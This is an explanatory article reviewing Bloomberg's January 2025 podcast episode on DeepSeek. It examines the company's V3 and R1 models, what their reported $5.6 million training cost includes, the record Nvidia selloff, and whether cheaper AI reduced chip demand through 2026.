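# Bloomberg's Big Take on DeepSeek: the January 2025 episode, its claims and what followed

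## What the episode said, and the day it described

"The DeepSeek Freak Out" is a 17-minute episode of The Big Take, a daily podcast from Bloomberg News. It came out on Monday 27 January 2025, the day the chipmaker Nvidia lost more market value than any company on Wall Street had ever lost in one day. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence company whose free chatbot had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart.

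Bloomberg's *Big Take* comes out every afternoon, so the episode had to explain the selloff on the day it happened. The only speakers are the host, Sarah Holder, and Jackie Davalos, who reports on AI for Bloomberg. Everything technical in the episode rests on what Davalos could establish by that afternoon. *Odd Lots*, another Bloomberg podcast, covered the same event in an emergency episode with an outside expert, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI.

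### The company and its two models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou, China, in July 2023. Its owner is High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses mathematical models to trade stocks, which Liang had set up with two university classmates. Liang had begun buying Nvidia chips in large numbers by 2021, so DeepSeek started out with computing power that few young companies have.

DeepSeek makes large language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. During training, chips adjust billions of numbers in the model, called weights or parameters, until its predictions are good. Inference is the computation done each time somebody uses the finished model. A developer pays for a training run once, but inference costs grow with every question. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt its models. It does not publish its training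 data, so "open weights" describes the models better than "open source".

DeepSeek-V3, which the company released in December 2024, is a general-purpose model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any given piece of text. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. Much of the network consists of small sub-networks, the "experts", and a router picks 8 of 256 for each piece of text, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains.

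DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out many steps of working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained it. The researchers started from V3's base model and gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as competition mathematics and coding exercises. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and a program scored each attempt on its final answer and layout, but not on the quality of its reasoning. To compare the attempts, the method subtracted the average of the 16 scores from each score and divided the result by their standard deviation.

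Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt comes out at about +1.7 and each wrong one at about −0.6. Training adjusts the weights to make right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers also grew much longer, with more checking and backtracking. This first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the team added readable worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1. Because its answers are longer, a reasoning model usually needs more computation per question than a model that answers at once.

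### From December to 27 January

Specialists had some warning. DeepSeek had released a preview of R1 in November 2024, and the V3 report in December mentions the R1 series because DeepSeek had used one of those models to improve V3's reasoning. V3's design was not new either. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture of experts through a 2020 Google translation system, the Mixtral model from the French company Mistral, and a DeepSeek paper from January 2024. It concludes that V3 was no "out-of-the-blue breakthrough", at least in its architecture, but notes that this is easier to see in hindsight.

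On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released R1 and advertised performance "on par with OpenAI-o1", the reasoning model that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was then selling. DeepSeek released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. DeepSeek's phone app had been out since 10 January.

On 24 January the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "one of the most amazing and impressive breakthroughs I've ever seen". Two days later he posted that it was "AI's Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that beat the United States into space in 1957. *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported before trading began on Monday that Nvidia was likely to open more than 10% down, a loss of about $350 billion.

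The day ended worse than that. The episode says Nvidia fell 17%, or $589 billion, and Constellation Energy, an electricity producer, fell 21%. The Associated Press's closing report, as carried by the Milwaukee Independent, supports these figures, with Nvidia down 16.9%, or about $590 billion, and Constellation down 20.8%. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* puts Nvidia's loss at $593 billion, based on data from the financial firm LSEG, more than double the previous record, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy US index, closed 3.1% lower.

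The losses were concentrated in companies that investors had expected to benefit from AI's growing need for chips and electricity. An index of chip companies fell 9.2%, its worst day since March 2020, and the power producer Vistra dropped 28.3%, more than any other stock in the S&P 500. Investors had bought power companies as a bet on data centers. Constellation, for example, planned to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to supply Microsoft. Yet 351 of the S&P 500's stocks rose that day, and so did the Dow Jones Industrial Average.

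The timing is odd, though, because DeepSeek's cost figure had been public since December and R1 since 20 January. On Wednesday 22 January, AI stocks rallied after President Trump announced Stargate, a private venture that planned to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure. On the 24th, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would invest up to $65 billion that year. What was new by Monday was mostly publicity, from Andreessen's posts and an app that had overtaken ChatGPT. Some investors quickly changed their minds. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2025) for 28 January shows Nvidia up 8.8% and the Nasdaq up 2.0%, so Nvidia recovered a little over two-fifths of its loss in a day and the Nasdaq almost two-thirds.

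### What Davalos told listeners

Davalos said DeepSeek had spent roughly $6 million to train its model. The company's own figure is $5.576 million, which covers only V3's final training run. The episode's explanation of the selloff depends on this low figure. If so small a budget can produce a rival to ChatGPT, American technology companies may be planning to spend far too much on chips and data centers, and their suppliers are worth less. Both Nvidia and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave reasons to doubt this. Davalos also said DeepSeek had found a workaround to US export controls, which require a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China.

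She was more careful than the episode's title. She called the market's reaction a "huge surprise" and said the evidence was not yet solid. Others expressed similar caution that day. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, told the Associated Press that the news out of China might be overstated, and Dan Ives, an analyst at Wedbush Securities, expected many people to be skeptical about which chips DeepSeek had used. Neal Khosla, a technology entrepreneur, had gone further in an online post on 24 January, claiming that DeepSeek was "faking" its low cost to justify a low price and hurt American competitors. He gave no evidence in the post, which Hetzner reproduces.

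Neither speaker names V3 or R1, which is a bigger weakness than any of the numbers. A listener hears about a single model that cost $6 million, matched the best American work and topped the App Store. The cost figure is for V3, but the claim to have matched OpenAI's best reasoning model is about R1, which needed further training on top of V3's base. A listener who combines the two would think R1 cost less than DeepSeek ever claimed.

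Davalos and Holder also leave out the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used to train V3. Nvidia made it for sale in China, with slower links between chips than its standard H100. Without that fact, "workaround" could mean smuggled hardware, clever engineering on weaker hardware, or a legal purchase, which have very different implications for US policy.

The episode also does not mention distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation matters here because a developer who uses it gets some of the benefit of somebody else's spending. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages in V3's training data contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models. It says DeepSeek did not deliberately include such text in the last phase of V3's initial training.

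The episode contains two smaller errors. It gets DeepSeek's age slightly wrong, as the company was eighteen months old at the time. It also calls the model open source, when DeepSeek had released the weights but not the training data. The second error is understandable, since DeepSeek's own announcement used the words "fully open-source model".

### How close R1 came to ChatGPT

In January 2025, "rivals ChatGPT" could mean rivaling GPT-4o, the general-purpose model most ChatGPT users talked to, or o1, which paying customers could also use. DeepSeek's researchers published scores for both next to their own. They took o1's results from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China.

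| Test | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, %) | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems, %) | 74.6 | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science, %) | 49.9 | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions, %) | 38.2 | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 759 | 1134 | 2029 | 2061 |
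| SWE-bench Verified (real software repairs, %) | 38.8 | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code, %) | 16.0 | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |

R1 and o1 were level in mathematics, since R1's 0.6-point lead on AIME is worth less than one question. o1 was ahead on graduate-level science and code editing, and far ahead on factual recall, where even GPT-4o beat R1. R1 was far ahead of GPT-4o in mathematics and programming. V3 scored about half as much as R1 on AIME, which shows how much R1's standing against o1 depended on the reasoning training.

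These are the developer's own measurements, but outside opinion agreed with them. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, in the ranking that corrects for length and formatting. Mowshowitz, in *On DeepSeek's r1*, judged it "still a notch below o1" in output quality but thought its price more than made up for it. As of December 2026, all of these models are long out of date. DeepSeek alone has since released V3.1, V3.2, V4 and V4.1, and the mathematics tests in the table no longer separate the leading systems.

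The price was the part of the story that anyone could check that day. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $60 per million output tokens for o1, while DeepSeek charged $0.55 and $2.19 for R1. That made R1 about 27 times cheaper to use. But these prices are for inference (running a trained model), so they are little evidence of what either company spent on training, or even of what it costs DeepSeek to answer a question, since a company can sell below cost.

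### The follow-up in May

Bloomberg returned to the subject on 22 May with *Who Is the Mysterious Founder of China's DeepSeek?* (2025), an episode of the show's weekly Asian edition. K. Oanh Ha interviewed Saritha Rai, who covers AI in Asia and who, with colleagues, had spoken to dozens of people familiar with Liang's work. Rai reported that High-Flyer had managed about $14 billion at its peak. This time Ha correctly attributed the $5.6 million to V3, and she compared it with an estimated $100 million for OpenAI's most advanced model. Rai thought skepticism about the figure was "warranted" and cited estimates that DeepSeek must have needed at least a billion dollars. She did not say whose estimates they were, and she was counting infrastructure, staff and time, so the two figures measure different things and could both be right. The episode also covered an accusation absent from the January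 episode, that DeepSeek had unlawfully taken data from OpenAI. A US House committee had made that finding in April, and the Chinese embassy called it groundless. Rai declined to pick a winner between the US and China, but her view had shifted: "a year ago I would not have called it as a close race." She also expected DeepSeek to face competition for its place in China, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were by then building models that outdid its last flagship.

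## What DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost includes and leaves out

The episode compared DeepSeek's roughly $6 million with the $65 billion that Meta planned to invest in 2025. Holder said that the DeepSeek figure left out some costs, but the two amounts measure such different things that the comparison means little.

DeepSeek's $5.576 million is the price of a final training run, the chip time that produces the released model. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, many of which fail, and the cost of buying chips, which go on to serve other models for years. Meta's $65 billion, by contrast, is a year of capital spending on data centers and other lasting assets.

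### How DeepSeek arrived at the figure

DeepSeek's researchers counted GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) and multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. For V3, they counted three stages: pre-training, which teaches the model to predict text; context extension, which lets it handle longer documents; and post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant. The table also includes the later cost of making R1 from V3's base model.

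| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating worked examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

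The V3 numbers are consistent with one another. Each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU hours, and DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives the 2,664,000 hours of pre-training. That is about 54 days on the company's 2,048 H800 chips.

The $2 hourly rent is hypothetical. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Even at $3 an hour, the V3 run would cost $8.4 million, which is still very cheap.

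The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the $5.6 million total leaves out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to see what it contributed.) The report's cost table also has no line for salaries or, apparently, for the early R1-type model whose outputs DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

DeepSeek first disclosed R1's cost in September 2025, in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of its paper in Nature, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took about 80 hours on the same chips. Including the worked examples, this was 5% of V3's GPU hours and brought the total cost of V3 and R1 to $5.87 million. The supplement's cost table leaves out DeepSeek's earlier trials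 with a smaller model on older A100 chips.

In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek had not said how much computing R1 took because the figure would reveal that it had more chips than people supposed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, had guessed that R1 was "probably very cheap" to make once V3 existed. If the accounting DeepSeek has since disclosed is right, Amodei was correct.

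The new number also caused the same confusion as before. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put the cost of making R1 at $300,000, although the article explains that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model.

### What DeepSeek spent altogether

DeepSeek has not published its total spending, so outsiders estimate it from the chips they think it owns. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek and its owner, High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800. They counted about 10,000 of each, so the rest would be mostly H20s, a version for the Chinese market that is less suited to training. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on GPUs, and estimated the full cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate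 them.

These are rough estimates from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek Debates*, a summary of the same report, gives the server cost as $1.3 billion. High-Flyer also uses some of the chips for trading, so the total is not purely an AI budget. Amodei's January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, values the 50,000 chips at around $1 billion, but it takes the number of chips from press reports and SemiAnalysis, so it does not independently confirm the estimates.

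Still, even a much smaller estimate would change the impression that $6 million gives. At $20,000 a chip, the price implied by Amodei's valuation, the 2,048 chips in the V3 run would have cost about $41 million to buy, or seven times the reported cost of the run. A newcomer could have rented them for two months, but it would not have known what to run on them. Patel and colleagues report that a team spent several months developing one of V3's main design features, which added costs for wages and GPU hours.

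The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* found estimates of V3's real cost ranging from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. That range seems more reasonable than $6 million or $1.6 billion. Charging the full $1.6 billion to V3 would be as misleading as the lower figure, since DeepSeek could use the same servers for R1, its chatbot and every model since.

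Patel and colleagues called the $6 million headline "wrong" and compared it to giving the price of one part as the price of a whole product. That criticism applies to the headlines more than to DeepSeek, which had labelled the number correctly. American companies' training figures should be read with the same care. Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model at the time, cost "a few $10M's" to train, though Anthropic had raised billions.

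### Why the run took so few GPU hours

Most of the saving came from V3's mixture of experts, because only a small part of the network works on each token. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. Two of them run the model forwards, and the other four work out how to adjust the weights. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

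6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If every token had passed through all 671 billion parameters, the run would have needed 18 times as much arithmetic. Different tokens go to different experts, so other tokens use the parameters that one token skips, and the whole network can store more than a 37-billion-parameter model could.

This design is hard to train well. If the router favors a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but too strong a penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bias, a number added to the score the router gives that expert for each token. The router then picks the eight experts with the highest totals. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of any overloaded expert and raises that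 of any underused one. The bias doesn't affect how much weight the chosen experts' outputs get, so it interferes less with what the model is learning.

A second saving concerns memory. While a language model is writing, it has to look back at the earlier text, and for every earlier token it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values. In long texts this store, the key-value cache, takes up a great deal of a chip's memory. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one much shorter vector per token in each layer:

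c = W₁h, then k = W₂c and v = W₃c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices learned in training. The chip stores the short vector c and a small vector that encodes the token's position, and can rebuild the keys k and values v from c when needed. Patel and colleagues say this cuts the cache by about 93%.

The smaller cache helps mainly when people use the model, so it did little to lower V3's pre-training cost. It probably helped more with R1, because reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind R1, requires the model to write a lot of text. Each batch contained 8,192 attempts, and each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, a limit that rose to 65,536 late in R1-Zero's training.

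DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number takes half the memory and Nvidia's chips process it faster, but it can have only 256 different values, so rounding errors can build up. To limit these errors, the researchers mixed 8-bit numbers with more precise ones. They describe V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had been doing it for some time. Both claims could be true, since those labs publish little about their methods. Other engineering hid the delays from the H800's slower links between chips.

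V3 looked most remarkable next to Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had released five months earlier. Meta reported using 30.84 million GPU hours to train it, 11 times V3's total. But Llama also uses 11 times as many parameters on each token, all 405 billion compared with V3's 37 billion, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15 trillion tokens. V3's mixture-of-experts design can therefore explain nearly the whole gap.

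### Whether V3 broke with the trend

AI developers expect the cost of reaching a given level of ability to fall every year as they find better designs and training methods. The question about V3 is whether it cost less to train than they would have expected from that trend.

Amodei thought it was not. He estimated that training costs fall about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before his essay, so he expected an equally good model to cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet, a gap he equated to about a factof of two in training cost, so he expected V3 to cost roughly an eighth as much as Sonnet. By this reasoning V3 was "on-trend at best". For Amodei, the news was that a Chinese company had been the first to demonstrate the expected saving.

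If Sonnet cost less than about $45 million, which is eight times V3's $5.576 million, then V3 was no better than the trend. Amodei's figure of "a few $10M's" fits comfortably under that threshold. Without his factor of two for V3's weaker performance, the threshold drops to between $17 million and $22 million, and V3 looks ahead of the trend. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how much worse V3 was, and the tests that DeepSeek published with R1 do not give a clear answer. Sonnet fixed 50.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified to V3's 42.0%, but V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME mathematics competition to Sonnet's 16.0%. Amodei called his factor generous to DeepSeek, but he was a competitor, and he was writing to defend export controls against the charge that V3 had made them pointless.

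Press (2025), in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, tested whether DeepSeek's reported GPU hours were believable by comparing them with standard formulas that predict the computation needed for training from a model's dimensions and the amount of text. Using V3's published dimensions, the formulas gave about 2.5 million GPU hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. Press estimated the cost at $2.9 million, lower than DeepSeek's $5.6 million mainly because he priced a GPU at $10,000 a year, or about $1.14 an hour. He concluded that V3 followed the known scaling laws but was at an especially favorable point within them.

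This is good evidence against the common suspicion in January 2025 that DeepSeek had faked the number, though it is not proof. Anyone can count V3's parameters because the weights are public, but as Amodei pointed out, outsiders cannot verify how many tokens DeepSeek used. Press's formulas also don't measure the resulting model's quality, so they cannot show whether V3 was unusually good for its training cost.

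Later research suggests that Amodei's fourfold rate was, if anything, too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, nine to twelve months would bring a four- to sixfold saving, even without Amodei's adjustment for quality.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a self-described quick analysis, gives a much higher estimate. It covers only "catch-up" progress, and finds that the computation needed to match an existing level of ability falls 16- to 60-fold a year. V3 was a catch-up model, so by this estimate its saving was ordinary. However, a commenter on the analysis objected that the result depended on including models like Llama 3.1 405B, whose developers were widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods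 with extra computing. If so, the estimated rate is too high, and Llama was also too easy a standard for V3 to beat.

Two years on, efficient training is clearly not unique to Chinese labs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this limit includes reinforcement learning. The limit is still about 30 times what V3's pre-training took, but lower than most outsiders had assumed.

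### Whether other companies' models did part of the work

DeepSeek's costs might also have been low because it distilled models that others had paid to develop. If so, the GPU hours in the table would be the same, but a company without access to those models' outputs could not get the same result for the same money.

In January 2025, media reports suggested that OpenAI researchers believed DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Patel and colleagues also thought some of DeepSeek's data came from those models, but did not explain how they knew. The House committee's finding followed in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek of distilling Claude. This was 13 months after R1's release, so the accusation probably bears more on DeepSeek's later models.

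DeepSeek gave its fullest reply to the scientists who reviewed the R1 paper for Nature, telling them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In a Nature article reprinted by Scientific American, Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek was right, but he said other labs' results with its method suggested that it works well enough without OpenAI's examples.

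The replications are stronger evidence than the denial because they don't depend on trusting DeepSeek. Copying o1 would also have been harder because OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning from users. Neither point rules out some kind of distillation, and DeepSeek has not released the training data that could settle the question. DeepSeek does admit that V3's web data included AI-written text, a smaller benefit that any company training on the recent web also gets. How much that text helped is unknown because nobody has published a version of V3 trained without it.

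## Whether cheaper AI models mean fewer chips sold

DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply, though not as cheaply as the headlines suggested. Investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January were betting that cheap models would mean fewer chips sold. So far they have been wrong, as Nvidia's quarterly sales doubled in the year to October 2026 while AI kept getting cheaper. But Davalos also asked whether all the spending on AI would pay off, and strong chip sales don't show whether it will.

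### What the $589 billion measures

Nvidia's shares fell from $142.62 on Friday 24 January to $118.51 on Monday (Athrappully, 2025, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion in Biggest Single-Day Market Loss in History*). With about 24.5 billion shares, the $24.11 drop cut the company's market value by roughly $590 billion, or 17%, from about $3.5 trillion.

Nvidia's market value fell by $589 billion because investors expected the company to make less profit in the future, and perhaps because they saw more risk in that profit. Nobody spent or destroyed that amount. Nvidia had much the same cash, staff and orders on Monday evening as on Friday, and most of its shareholders sold nothing.

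Small changes in expectations can move a share price a long way. A textbook formula values a company whose profits grow at a steady rate forever:

value = next year's profit ÷ (r − g)

Here r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the growth rate. If r is 8% and g is 5%, the company is worth 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their forecast of g to 4.4%, it is worth 28 times, or 17% less. Nvidia's growth was much faster and less steady, but the example shows a 17% fall needn't mean investors expected sales to collapse.

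The loss was also a record largely because Nvidia was so big. In percentage terms, it was only the company's worst fall since March 2020. Bloomberg reported, in an article reprinted by The Edge Singapore, that Nvidia selloffs were behind eight of the ten largest one-day losses of market value in the S&P 500. *DeepSeek*, a Fortune newsletter (Nusca, 2025), put Nvidia's gain over the previous three years at nearly $3 trillion, so Monday's loss erased about a fifth of that gain.

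### The sellers' argument

The case for selling Nvidia rested on three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can train equally good models with far less computation.
2. Other labs will copy DeepSeek's methods.
3. Those labs will keep the savings instead of building better models or serving more users.
4. Nvidia will therefore sell fewer chips.

The claim about training is largely true. But if Amodei was right that V3 was roughly on trend, investors should already have expected such a saving.

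DeepSeek's work was also easy to copy, because the company had published its model's weights and described its methods. Competitors also came under pressure to charge less. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, written within weeks of the selloff, reports that OpenAI had already cut its prices twice. It also describes OpenAI's 31 January release of o3-mini, a new reasoning model, as a response to DeepSeek, but OpenAI had announced that model in December.

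The argument fails because labs are unlikely to keep the savings. A lab that can train today's model for a tenth of the cost can also spend its old budget on a much better one, and if it doesn't, a competitor probably will. Amodei argued in his January essay that efficiency gains usually lead AI companies to spend more on training, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. Consistent with this, Zuckerberg announced Meta's $65 billion plan a month after DeepSeek published V3's cost and four days after it released R1.

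Even if the world buys more AI chips, Nvidia could still lose business to other suppliers. Its best chips had their clearest advantage in training. Nusca's newsletter pointed out that AMD and Groq were strong competitors in inference, while Google and Amazon designed their own chips. It also noted that Nvidia could sell more with a smaller share of a larger market. For example, 60% of a $200 billion market is worth more than 80% of a $100 billion market.

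### The Jevons paradox

One of the episode's two replies to the sellers was a statement from Nvidia, which called DeepSeek's work "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling", as *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025) reports. Test-time scaling means getting better answers by spending more computation on each question, as reasoning models do when they write out their working. If a new model needs a tenth of the computation per token but writes 20 times as many tokens per answer, each answer takes twice as much computation as before.

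The other reply came from Nadella, whose post began "Jevons paradox strikes again!" He predicted that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as the technology became more efficient. The English economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal, because people would find many new uses for cheaper power. Fortune (2025) reported that Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, made a similar argument about computing and wrote that "the markets are getting it wrong".

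People usually buy more of something when it gets cheaper. The Jevons paradox is the stronger claim that use can grow by more than enough to cancel out the saving. If the cost of an AI task falls to a tenth and people use AI five times as much, total spending halves. At ten times the use, spending stays the same, and at twenty times it doubles.

Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 10^ε and spending by 10^(ε−1), so spending rises only if ε is above 1. Fivefold growth in use corresponds to an ε of about 0.7, and twentyfold growth to about 1.3. When the price falls because better software needs less computation, total computation changes by the same factor as spending.

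Nadella offered no evidence about where AI stood on this scale, and past efficiency gains have had different effects. According to NPR Illinois' *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025), most economists who study modern energy markets find that extra use cancels only a small part of the saving. Somebody who buys a more efficient car may drive more, but seldom enough to burn as much fuel as before. The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson gives examples of opposite effects on jobs. Jets let each pilot carry people farther and faster, and demand for pilots rose because people flew much more. Farm machinery reduced demand for farmers, who went from 40% of American workers around 1900 to under 2%, because people can eat only so much.

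In January 2025, demand for AI looked more like demand for air travel than for food. AI was new, and its cost was holding back companies that wanted to use it more. It was reasonable to expect demand to grow quickly, though both replies came from companies, Microsoft and Nvidia, with a lot to gain from that belief. Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons* makes this point about technology executives in general. Nadella's position also differed from Nvidia's. Microsoft buys chips and sells AI services, so cheaper models could help it even if Nvidia's sales suffered.

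### Why prices fell on 27 January

If investors respond quickly to public information, Nvidia's shares should have fallen weeks or at least days earlier. The most likely reason for the delay is that few investors had been paying attention. The weekend's publicity reached people who don't read technical reports, and Monday was their first chance to trade.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) supports this account, but relies partly on market commentary from the time. It reports that prices moved mainly between 24 and 27 January, after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses of the model had circulated. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) also dates the peak of public attention to 27 January. But its researchers chose that date using app rankings, press coverage and the selloff itself, so it isn't independent evidence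 that attention caused the selloff.

Some commentators thought DeepSeek's low training cost had frightened investors more than R1's abilities had. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* compares R1 with Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026 without a similar claim about cheap training. Nvidia's shares fell 4.6% around that release, against 17.0% for R1. The difference fits the commentators' view, but two events are very little evidence, and other news was moving the market both times. By July 2026, investors had also seen Nvidia recover from the DeepSeek selloff, which may have made them calmer. They still responded to K3 almost immediately, perhaps because they had learned to watch Chinese releases.

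High share prices probably made the fall worse. The Kent Clark Center noted that gains in the US market had come increasingly from a few technology companies. Many investors expected those companies to collect most of the profits from AI. That helps explain why doubts about those profits could push share prices down so far, but not why prices fell on that particular Monday.

### What happened to chip sales

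Nvidia had more than made up the loss by July 2025, when it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Its sales are better evidence on the sellers' argument than its market value. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, they reached $115.8 billion, more than double the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. Data centers brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93%, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

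Large technology companies did not cut their AI spending. Microsoft alone spent almost $35 billion on AI infrastructure in the three months to September 2025. In its October 2026 quarter, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data center products to "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centers, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Those sales nearly equaled Meta's total planned investment for 2025.

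AI kept getting cheaper while all this happened. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms were improving about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, matching a January 2025 model in October 2026 took less than a twentieth of the computation it had originally needed.

These trends contradict the sellers' forecast, but they don't prove that Nadella was right about the cause. Showing a Jevons paradox would require knowing how many chips companies would have bought if AI had not become more efficient. They also bought chips because models could do more and because their competitors were buying. Growth has slowed since the start of the boom, too. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 217% in the fiscal year to January 2024 and 110% year over year in the October 2026 quarter.

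Anyone judging the sellers by Nvidia's share price in November 2026 could have reached the opposite conclusion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after revelations about his private life, and US regulators were examining the company's accounting. *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008* (Dina, 2026) reported that Nvidia had lost $2.6 trillion of market value in the seven weeks to 20 November. The inquiry was at an early stage and may come to nothing, but it is a reason for some caution about the sales figures.

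The board reinstated Huang on 23 November, and the shares rose 31% that day to $164.50, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Surges 31% as Jensen Huang Returns as CEO on November 23* (2026). That implies a price of about $125.50 on the previous Friday, 12% below the price before the DeepSeek selloff. The rise added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value (Hong, 2026, *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang*), far more than the DeepSeek selloff had erased, without a matching increase in chip sales over the weekend.

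### Whether the spending will pay

Nvidia's customers will earn back what they spend on its chips only if people pay enough for the AI that runs on them, and this was the harder part of Davalos's question.

There are good reasons to worry about overinvestment. In September 2026, The Wall Street Journal put AI investment at 3.6% of US economic output, compared with 2.2% for the railroads of the 1800s and 1.1% for the internet build-out around 2000. Companies first paid for most of this from their own earnings, but by 2026 they were relying heavily on borrowing. Part of the demand for Nvidia's chips also depends on Nvidia's own money. In September 2025, the company announced a plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which uses its chips.

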